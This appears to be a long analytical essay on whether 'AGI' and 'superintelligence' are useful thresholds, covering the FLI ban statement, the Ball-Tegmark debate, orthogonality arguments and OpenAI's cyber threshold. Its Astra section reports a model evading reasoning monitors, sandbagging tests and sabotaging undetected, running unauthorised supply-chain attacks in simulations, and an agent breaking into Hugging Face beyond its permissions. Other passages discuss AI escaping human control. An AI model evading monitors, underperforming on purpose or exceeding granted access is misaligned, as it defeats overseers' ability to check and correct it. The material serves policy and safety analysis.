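*Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and improves with more of them or better organisation. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

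Each form suits different tasks. Someone who worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. The group does better when the work divides into parts. Bostrom thinks any of the three could eventually create the other two, so in the long run they could all do the same things.

As a minimum, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed, completing about two hundred years of thinking every week. This minimum relies on the scientists' speed and number, and better-quality thinking would be an addition to it. MIRI concedes that the need for experiments would slow the nation down, but expects it to plan as carefully as the designers of space probes, who can run few tests.

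Greater numbers might not help so much. Phil Goetz, commenting on *Superintelligence 5*, reported from an unpublished analysis that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. Goetz blamed the way science is organised, while others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. Artificial scientists might avoid the organisational problem, since they could share memories and work as identical copies, but they would still face the harder discoveries that remain.

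The three forms also differ in how much they look like thresholds. Speed and numbers grow with the hardware, so where to put a threshold is a choice. Quality suggests a step, like the one from other animals to people, but nobody knows how to measure it, and it is unclear what "twice the quality" would mean.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

FLI put the argument to the public in a single sentence on 22 October 2025, and Bloomberg reported it that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". A short preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

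FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026, as FLI's website now dates it), defines superintelligence more loosely, as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". A system that narrowly beat everyone at six in ten cognitive tasks would meet this definition but not the preamble's.

ControlAI's Canadian campaign uses a third kind of definition. According to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*, the campaign defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". This makes the claim that nobody could control a superintelligence true by definition. It also makes it harder to show that companies are about to build one, because rising scores on tests of ability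 are no longer enough evidence.

The unusual mixture of signatories includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and the Pope's adviser on AI, Paolo Benanti. *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

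Because both conditions have to hold, the public could keep the prohibition in place even if every scientist thought superintelligence was safe. In FLI's own US poll, 64% said that nobody should develop it until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the present lack of regulation. Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence" seems to count everyone outside that 5%, presumably including people with no opinion. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of Americans think superhuman AI should never be developed, and they would be hard to persuade with any evidence of safety.

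The sentence leaves open who would decide whether either condition had been met, and whether "public" means one country or the whole world. Supporters also read it differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, told FLI it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Senator Bernie Sanders has since gone further than the signatories by proposing a permanent ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

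### Ball's objections and Tegmark's reply

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks any workable version of the ban would be far less attractive than the sentence people signed. He and Tegmark debated it in 2025 on the podcast Doom Debates, and the host, Shapira, published the transcript as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

Ball said a ban would have to be a law that defines what it prohibits. He imagined a future GPT-7 that had solved the open problems of mathematics, was speeding up several sciences, including AI research, and was better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning. He expected something like it by about 2030 and didn't think it would be inherently dangerous, but he asked how it could not count as superintelligent. Legislators trying to prevent what Tegmark feared might well ban this system instead.

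Ball also objects to the conditions for lifting the ban. He thinks researchers can't establish whether superintelligence is safe by speculating. They have to build it, or large parts of it, and study it in a constrained setting. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do that, and it would have a monopoly, perhaps a worldwide one. Ball worries much more about a few people using AI to rule everyone else than about AI taking over and killing large numbers of people. He put the probability of an AI takeover of that kind at around 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if AI remains unregulated.

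Tegmark answered that the law doesn't need to define superintelligence. Regulators could list the outcomes that society won't accept, such as an AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons or overthrows the government, and leave companies to convince independent experts that the risk is small enough. He compared this to nuclear power, where he said a company must calculate that a meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years before it can start building. The Statement was deliberately vague. People agreed that child pornography should be illegal before experts worked out the details of the law, and Tegmark hoped for the same sequence here. Ball preferred to learn from accidents and then regulate, which had worked for cars, but Tegmark thought this approach unsuitable for hydrogen bombs or superintelligence because even one accident would be unacceptable.

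This deals with the problem of definition, but it also gives up much of the ban. As Ball pointed out, Tegmark had described a licensing system. It would cover any dangerous AI, superintelligent or not, so the threshold would matter very little. Ball had doubts about licensing too, because aviation regulators certify an aircraft largely part by part, and he couldn't see an equivalent for a system that can do almost anything. He also expected people whose jobs were at risk to use the licence to block useful models. Tegmark agreed that this could happen, and that the signatories had joined for different reasons. Mullen was worried about national security, Bannon about workers living on handouts, and religious leaders about human dignity. Tegmark would be happy to begin with one light requirement, a quantitative case that a new system won't overthrow the US government.

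Tegmark said less about how anyone could make that case without building the system. The comparison with reactors is limited because engineers can calculate the risk of a meltdown from physics and tested components, while AI has no comparable theory. MIRI largely accepts Ball's point about evidence but draws the opposite conclusion. It thinks the decisive test of any method would be on a system that could take over, and that a failure there would be final. It therefore wants a long delay, possibly lasting several generations of researchers.

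If MIRI is right, scientists may never reach the consensus the Statement requires, and the conditional ban would be permanent in practice. If Ball is right that constrained tests are informative, a ban would stop researchers from gathering the evidence needed to lift it. Much depends on how well results from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Researchers can study that now by checking whether what they learned from one generation of models holds for the next, although this can't settle what will happen with the first system able to take over.

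MIRI's own draft treaty supports Ball's doubt that a real ban would look attractive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) together outside monitored facilities. People could go on using existing AI. The paper acknowledges that the treaty would forgo useful capabilities, impose costs on industry and open some paths to authoritarian rule, but argues that the alternative is worse. That may be so, but many people who signed a one-sentence statement about superintelligence probably didn't picture a limit that would rule out another DeepSeek-R1.

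### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon (2021) raise a different objection, about logic, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reduce the case to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

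They argue that a machine can escape human control only if it has general intelligence, meaning the kind humans have, but more of it. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board, so it isn't a threat, however well it plays. In the stories where such a program kills people in order to win, it has first reasoned about the world outside the game and recognized that people can turn it off. Orthogonality, however, is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach whatever goal one has been given. A mind with general intelligence could also reconsider the goal itself, as an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that winning doesn't matter and let the child win.

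Müller and Cannon conclude that the argument fails whether the word has one meaning or two. If it has two, the conclusion doesn't follow, and if it has one, at least one premise is false. They illustrate this with AlphaGo+++, an imaginary superhuman Go machine. People who warn of extinction suppose it could realise that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but they don't seem to suppose it could realise that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find no principled reason to allow the first realisation and exclude the second. They still think a highly capable instrumental system could cause enormous damage if people designed or used it badly.

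The fullest reply, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021), argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. AlphaGo+++ can consider any thought that a person can, but considering a thought is different from accepting it. Greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. When a machine considers changing its goal, it can judge the change only by its present goal. A paperclip maximiser would compare how many paperclips it would get by keeping its goal or by switching to, say, protecting ecosystems. Keeping the goal would nearly always yield more. (Häggström allows for exceptions, as when a more powerful AI offers a mountain of paperclips in return for the switch.) The machine could understand that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments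 and still do it, because its goal has nothing to do with them.

According to Häggström, the objection would succeed only under a demanding form of moral realism, in which objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Häggström doubts this view but gives it some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. Even if the view were true, human survival would not be guaranteed. If pleasure were all that mattered morally, a perfectly moral machine might rearrange the matter in human brains to produce more of it.

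Häggström answers the charge of ambiguity. "General" can mean that the machine is good at reaching goals in many settings, and such a machine could plan around its opponents without sharing their values. The reply is less secure as a prediction about real systems, because it depends on the machine having a fixed final goal. Häggström admits some circularity here and remarks that people may not have final goals. An AI that training has left with competing tendencies might revise them on reflection, as people do. This possibility is a problem for the paperclip story, but it offers little reassurance because nobody can say in which direction the AI would revise them.

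### Where the argument needs a sharp line

If intelligence means skill at reaching goals across many settings, both the skill and the number of settings come in degrees. Most of the argument still holds in that case. The claims that AI can far exceed people and that companies are heading that way require only that some systems can be more intelligent than others. The claim that training produces unintended aims applies to today's models as well as future ones.

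The claim that nobody could correct a superintelligence requires a point beyond which the machine would win if people tried to stop it. MIRI calls this the point of no return and identifies it with the arrival of superintelligence. But where the point lies depends as much on the people opposing the machine as on the machine itself, including how well they have secured their computers, how much control they have already handed over to AI, and whether they have other AI systems to help them. A system that was superb at hacking and persuasion but mediocre at everything else might be past the point, while one that narrowly beat the experts at every task might not be, especially if it ran on a few well-guarded machines. So there may well be a real threshold, but it need not be where the definitions of superintelligence put it.

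How suddenly control would be lost also matters. If it slipped away gradually, developers would see small failures first and could learn from them, as Ball expects. MIRI's fear of a single decisive attempt assumes that developers would learn too little from the early failures or have no time to act on them. How much time they would have depends partly on how fast AI can improve itself.

Enforcement needs the most precise threshold, because inspectors and courts have to know what is prohibited. That threshold has to come before superintelligence, since on MIRI's account it would be too late by then. The less certain people are about the point of no return, the larger the margin for error has to be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, and it sets its limit low for that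 reason. The term "superintelligence" can still indicate the direction of the danger, and Tegmark uses it only for that purpose.

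## The case for replacing the terms with specific milestones

In 2026 Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued that AI has come too close to "AGI" for the term to be much use. A term that indicates only a general direction works best when the goal is far away. Toner wants people to prepare together for extremely advanced AI, and thinks the term has begun to hinder that.

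### Why "AGI" worked better from a distance

Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In the early 2000s, each AI system did one thing, such as filtering spam or reading zip codes. Every version of AGI lay in roughly the same direction, so it hardly mattered which one a speaker meant. The best systems now meet some definitions and fall well short of others. Toner points out that serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away. One speaker may mean o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, with access to tools, while another may mean a system that could run civilisation without humans.

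The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving uses a similar analogy but draws a different conclusion. In June 2026 he compared the approach to AGI with driving to the Bay Area. Someone setting out from New York can head west without choosing between San Francisco and San Jose, but has to choose before the last few exits. On this view, people disagree more about AGI because it is close, and their disagreement doesn't show that the concept was incoherent. An earlier forum post, *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It’s Near*, makes the same argument using a holiday in New York. Travellers who live far away easily agree to buy plane tickets, and only later argue about whether to visit Brooklyn or Broadway, and then about which show to see.

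Toner would agree that the concept once made sense. But while Irving treats the growing disagreement as evidence of how near AGI is, she treats it as a reason to change the vocabulary. She also distinguishes how far away superintelligence is from how long it will take to get there. The comparison with driving assumes that the destination is small relative to the journey, since anyone who reaches one end of the Bay Area can be at the other within a few hours. If getting from o3 to a system that runs civilisation takes decades, people could be inside the cloud and still a long way from most of what worries them.

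*Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* argues that disagreement about whether AGI has already arrived suggests it is close, since people seldom have that argument about a technology that is nowhere near. A commenter mocked this by pointing out that people also disagree about what the second coming will look like. That objection works against treating any disagreement as a sign of closeness, but the post relies only on disagreement about whether AGI has arrived. This is still weak evidence, because a term with several meanings would produce the same argument as soon as a system met the least demanding one.

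Using the word loosely also creates a problem for people who are worried about AI. The writer Benjamin Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that saying AGI is already here invites the reply that it can't be such a big deal, because life goes on much as before. People may then ignore warnings about systems that really could do almost everything humans can.

### What could replace the terms

Toner finds that people mainly use "AGI" either to predict that something will change abruptly once AI reaches a certain point or to say that AI still has a long way to go. She thinks "superintelligence" is still a good word for the second purpose because, although it is fuzzy too, it is far enough from present systems to give a direction. That may be optimistic, since the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI already use three different definitions of it between them, and one reader of Toner's essay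 replied that misleading definitions were starting to appear.

To help predict an abrupt change, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" by its effects. In Todd's summary, it is AI capable of causing social and economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution. A system that isn't very general could qualify, such as one that is superb at scientific research but poor at most other jobs. This is an advantage if such a system would change the world as much as a general one. But Todd notes that the definition doesn't help anyone work out which systems will have that effect. It may also be hard to apply while the change is happening. Toner reports that some of the people who have thought most about this expect huge transformations that don't necessarily show up in economic statistics, so she prefers indicators such as energy use.

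*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues, grades AI systems by ability instead of effects. Most levels are percentiles of skilled adults, and a system has to match the median skilled adult to count as "competent". Morris and colleagues reject definitions based on how a machine works, partly because scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine has attributes such as consciousness. Morris told Scientific American that people appreciate having "a very practical, empirical definition". According to Todd, the paper's 2025 update still rated the best systems as "emerging" rather than "competent", although other people declared AGI achieved that year.

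The percentile cut-offs are less exact than they look. One of Todd's readers objects that a mathematician can do far more with good software than with pencil and paper, so a machine's percentile depends on the tools and time given to the people it is compared with. People also can't tell from a percentile what will change when a system reaches it.

Shane Legg, one of Morris's co-authors, has a simpler cut-off. His "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. This is a lower bar than matching experts, but it excludes a system that wins mathematics prizes and still makes mistakes that hardly any adult would make. Legg reserves "full AGI" for a system that can do everything human minds can, including the work of the greatest scientists and composers.

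Toner would rather name the change a speaker expects and the ability that would cause it. She gives four examples:

- Fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion.
- AI as adaptable as humans, which could lead to massive job losses that people never recover from.
- Self-sufficient AI, which could supply its own power and hardware and so would have no need to keep people around.
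- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how people treat it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, divides the route more finely. As Todd describes its scheme, an "automated coder" can replace an AI project's whole software engineering staff, and a "superhuman AI researcher" can automate all of its research. The group also sets a numerical threshold for superintelligence, which must lead the best humans at almost every cognitive task by twice as much as they lead the median professional. If the median chess professional were rated 2,500 and the world champion 2,850, the machine would need a rating of 3,550. This calculation is possible because chess has a rating scale, which diplomacy and scientific judgement lack.

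### Three predictions about AGI, made specific

The difference between these definitions matters when people predict what will follow AGI. One common prediction is that AI will then improve itself, faster and faster. This requires AI that can automate AI research, but not AI that can run a restaurant or try a court case, and Todd thinks automated AI research could come before AI that can do most other jobs. Minimal AGI would not be enough by itself, because a typical person can't do frontier AI research. To test for automated AI research, Todd suggests asking whether a company's progress would slow down more if it stopped using the AI or if it fired all its human researchers. This test is useful, but AI could pass it while people were still doing a good share of the work, so it marks an earlier point than full automation.

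Another prediction is that most people will permanently lose their jobs. When machines took over farm work, people moved to factory and office jobs that machines couldn't do. Job losses would be permanent only if AI could also take the new jobs about as soon as they appeared, which is why Toner ties this prediction to adaptability. A system that needed months of data collection and engineering for each occupation might meet OpenAI's charter definition and still leave people time to move. Chollet's definition, based on how efficiently a system learns, fits better. The prediction also depends on price and, for manual jobs, on robots. That is why Todd lists remote work and all economically important work as separate milestones.

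The third prediction is that AI will be able to do without people. A system could match every office worker in the world and still depend on miners, electricians and the staff of chip factories. To do without them, it would have to control machines that could produce its power and hardware and repair themselves. Gubrud's 1997 definition of AGI, which includes running mines and factories, is much closer to this than definitions that leave out physical work. But self-sufficiency isn't necessary for every catastrophe. A system that still needed people could kill many of them by mistake, or coerce them into keeping the power on. The milestone only marks the point at which a hostile system would no longer have a practical reason to keep anyone alive.

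A person could reasonably accept one of these predictions and reject the other two, and different evidence bears on each. Progress in robotics matters a great deal to self-sufficiency but very little to automated AI research. Moral status is harder to assess because no test of ability would settle it. A mouse may deserve moral consideration even though it can't do paid work. Toner's wording for this milestone makes the stakes clear but doesn't explain how to tell when AI has reached it.

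### How OpenAI's "Critical" threshold worked in practice

AI companies already use such milestones in their safety frameworks, which are policies that link specific abilities to specific safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. For self-improvement, "Critical" means fully automated AI research. One sign would be AI producing an advance like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

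A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI's policy is then to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

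GPT-6 Astra was the first model to test this rule. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, which was still in development. It paused internal Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all its use as an agent, including in training. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had built a chain of attacks that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer behind it. It had also found two unknown flaws during a test meant to use known ones. OpenAI released the model on 3 September.

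OpenAI never announced a complete halt. It paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some for Astra, but attributes that pause to the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra played no part. By 28 August it had restarted a large training run that it had held back for longer. The framework would allow development to continue if OpenAI had already specified a Critical standard. *Path to Astra* gives two general requirements: safeguards must stop malicious users from carrying out serious attacks, and they must quickly contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. It concludes that Astra's safeguards are sufficient, but outsiders would find that hard to check because the requirements don't include a measurable level of protection.

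Still, the rating affected how OpenAI trained, released and monitored Astra. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more dangerous requests, and it refused 91.5% of them in a test of attempts to get round its restrictions, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other filters to catch requests that the model doesn't refuse. The company at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions. It admitted that this would also hinder some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the monitoring at about 20%.

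OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but this safeguard was weaker on Astra than on its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI adds that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. In tests that tempted the models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of cases and Astra in none.

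The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported a less reassuring result on 28 September. In its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The two results come from different tests, so both can be right. But a capability threshold couldn't have settled the matter, because it measures what a model can do, not what it tends to do.

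AISI also tested the ability itself. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, that AISI built to find out whether a model could discover a way in that nobody had planted. This is close to the second half of OpenAI's definition, which covers new attacks on well-protected targets. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra, the next version, broke in on all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and one run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

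In April, Claude Mythos Preview had the best result on a much easier network, completing the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. Constantin reports that the December results led the institute to support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended.

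A threshold can be fuzzy too. The security company Irregular tested the first Astra model on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate on hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Someone could use that result to argue that Astra can't yet break into "many" well-protected critical systems. But this disagreement is much smaller than the one over AGI, and more tests could narrow it. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI also used the launch to welcome an "AGI era". AISI could check the cyber rating by building a network and letting the model attack it, but to check the AGI claim it would first have had to choose a definition of AGI.

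### Objections to relying on a list

A list covers only dangers that somebody has thought of. OpenAI tracks an ability only if there is a plausible route from it to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The ability must also be measurable, and the harm must be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. An unforeseen danger fails the first requirement. The slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be hard to measure, so it could easily fail the second.

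The 2025 framework also moved long-range autonomy, and the ability to replicate, gather resources and resist shutdown, from the tracked list to a list of topics for further research, because OpenAI thought it didn't yet understand the threats well enough. These are nearly the same abilities that most concern people who worry about instrumental convergence. And AI agents broke into Hugging Face before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, so staying below that threshold didn't prevent a serious incident.

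The obvious remedy is to add to the list as people learn more. Some additions will come too late, but the word "superintelligence" wouldn't help anyone detect an unforeseen danger either. Tegmark's proposal is somewhat better because it requires the developer to show that a system is safe instead of waiting for someone else to identify a danger. But the developer can still only address dangers that somebody has imagined.

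Specific milestones may also fail to move the public. Todd admits that the AI Futures Project's terms are much less catchy than "AGI" and that "transformative AI" never caught on. Toner quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's complaint that "bloodless phrases like 'cognitive tasks'" make people's eyes glaze over. Cotra prefers to describe vivid outcomes, such as everyone being dead or civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. These are easy to understand, but they couldn't be used to trigger a safeguard because it would be too late by the time they happened. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who also want specific goals for research, suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings" if the field needs one shared aim. That aim is vaguer than AGI, though few people would object to it.

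It may be best to use different words for different purposes. A campaign can use "superintelligence" to explain why people should care, and a safety team can use a cyber threshold to decide when to restrict a model. Campaigners might not lose much by giving up "AGI". Todd reports that only about 10% of the public and about 70% of people at the biggest AI conference know what the letters stand for.

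The best-supported objection is that a company can change its own list of milestones. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. In August 2026, with Astra close to the Critical threshold, OpenAI began rewriting the framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times had reported that in July the company broke up the team that assessed these risks, although OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A rewrite can make rules stricter, and there were good reasons for one after the Hugging Face incident, but a rule hardly binds a company that can change it just as it starts to apply.

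Outside tests such as AISI's make it harder for a company to deny that a model has reached a threshold, but they don't determine what the company must do next. Legislators could write thresholds and responses into law, or companies could agree on them, so that a cautious company wouldn't fall behind its rivals. OpenAI has proposed such an agreement, under which developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each of a series of limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, which became harder with Astra. The proposal doesn't specify where that limit lies or how a company would pass the check. It also defines the limits by how far AI may exceed human abilities, so companies would again have to decide which humans and abilities to use for the comparison.

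## The case that there is no such threshold

Toner wants to replace AGI with better milestones, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think it is a mistake to look for a milestone at all. Their *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) argues that if a company announced AGI tomorrow, by any definition, businesses, governments and safety researchers would have no reason to change their plans. Sceptics usually answer such announcements by pointing out that nobody agrees on what AGI means. Narayanan and Kapoor question why anyone would need a definition, since AGI's arrival ought to be obvious if it were as momentous as people say.

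### Why a bomb test was a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project. Nobody who watched the first test could doubt that the bomb worked, and its use soon helped to end a war and changed world politics. The two expect that people will not be able to observe when AGI has been achieved, and that it will not have immediate effects.

Their evidence that people couldn't observe such a threshold is the reaction to OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. Suppose a later system had the same design but could always find the right web page, and could download and run any code it needed. Language models play chess badly, but this system would be superhuman at it because it would download a chess program. It might well satisfy several definitions of AGI, yet it would fail at many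 real tasks and couldn't learn a new skill from experience unless its developer retrained it. People would disagree about such a system because they would be thinking of different jobs, and the gap between a general ability and a useful product varies greatly between jobs.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a longer essay the pair wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the argument about effects. It separates inventing AI methods from making products, and both of these from adoption and diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use. Each stage has its own speed limits, because firms have to build products, train staff and reorganise work, and legislators have to settle the rules. Electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread. Even in the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and it was remarkable for how long it lasted. People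 also move to new tasks as machines take over old ones, so the "most economically valuable work" at which a machine would have to outperform people keeps changing.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to the idea that the first country to build AGI will dominate the world. They argue that hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI models, so rivals catch up within months, and that such a short lead means little if the benefits take decades to arrive. They think the country that uses AI most effectively will gain the most. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most a year behind in models, but that China was well behind the United States in cloud computing and workforce training. They also point out that the people running a government-funded "Manhattan Project for AGI" would have no way of knowing when they had finished.

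Observability is the weaker half of the comparison. Nobody could have named the day the Industrial Revolution began, yet it changed nearly everything. An unclear starting point makes "AGI achieved" a poor signal for action, but it is little evidence of how different life will be afterwards.

Diffusion is the better argument, though it applies to jobs and growth rather than attacks. The pair admit in a later essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. The essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the labour market but thinks AI's dangers are abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. They argue that defenders have the same tools as attackers. Programs that find software flaws faster than any human have been free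 for years, and defenders, who know their own systems best, came to depend on them. But they concede that attackers had the advantage for a while when viruses first spread through the internet, and that AI might disrupt the balance again. Given this concession, the subtitle of *AGI is not a milestone*, which rules out sudden effects from crossing any threshold of capability, is much easier to defend for employment than for hacking.

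### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the common fear of losing control of AGI confuses capability with power. They define capability as a system's capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as its ability to change the world, which depends on what people let it do. They illustrate the confusion with a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Some items on Amodei's list are capabilities, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing very good novels. Others, such as ordering materials and directing experiments, are things that even a very capable model can't do until someone permits it, for example by connecting it to a laboratory.

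Those who reject the idea of a threshold conclude that no level of capability makes human control impossible. In their view, people can keep deciding what AI systems are connected to, and companies have commercial reasons to supervise AI because unsupervised systems do expensive damage. Regulation can strengthen those reasons where they are too weak.

The distinction is a useful correction to any definition that puts the danger entirely in the machine, but some capabilities are ways of getting power. A system that can break into computers can obtain permissions nobody gave it, as the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face did. A system that is very good at persuasion could get people to grant it permissions. OpenAI's test environment may have been poor, and a better one may have contained the agent, but more capable systems need stronger barriers.

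People may also hand power to AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to force firms to do so, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think the incentives mostly favour supervision, as they have with self-driving cars. Both could be right about different industries. Firms have a reason to supervise self-driving cars because a crash is visible and somebody has to pay for it. If people gradually lose influence over many small decisions, there may never be an incident that anyone can take to court.

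### Three kinds of definition, each with a flaw

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, definitions of AGI measure a system's impact on the world, its internal workings or its behaviour in controlled tests.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its impact, as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Such AI would clearly be important, but whether a system meets this definition depends on what society permits as well as on what the system can do. An AI system can't do everything a medical researcher does unless society allows it to run large experiments on people, which critics of the threshold idea say society shouldn't and won't allow. No laboratory test can therefore settle whether a system meets the definition. People would find out only after AI had spread through the economy, too late for the definition to serve as a warning.

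Definitions based on internal workings ask whether a system understands causes, plans and acquires skills as people do. Researchers can't easily observe this, so they test behaviour instead. The best-known test is the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Developers keep building systems that pass such tests without having the humanlike mind the tests were meant to detect. These definitions are also less useful to anyone concerned mainly with AI's effects, because a system with uneven abilities could transform society long before it worked like a human mind.

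The third kind, based on behaviour, is the most common and usually relies on benchmark scores. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, defines parity between humans and machines by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Developers can then improve a system's exam score without making the system more useful.

This last flaw is more serious the further the test is from what people want to know. An exam is a poor guide to whether AI could run a hospital, but AISI's simulated company network was a fairly good guide to whether a model could break into a real one. So the objection is strong against any test for AGI, which would have to stand for thousands of different activities, and much weaker against a threshold for one dangerous ability.

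Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a threshold of that narrower kind could exist. They doubt that AI can speed up AI research without limit, since researchers would still have to collect real-world data and pay for computing. But they admit that they could be wrong, in which case some effects might be sudden even if adoption stayed slow. They therefore want early warning systems for self-improvement. Meeting a definition of AGI wouldn't provide that warning, because a system could meet one while still far from able to improve itself, or could improve itself without meeting any.

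### Six traps in aiming for AGI

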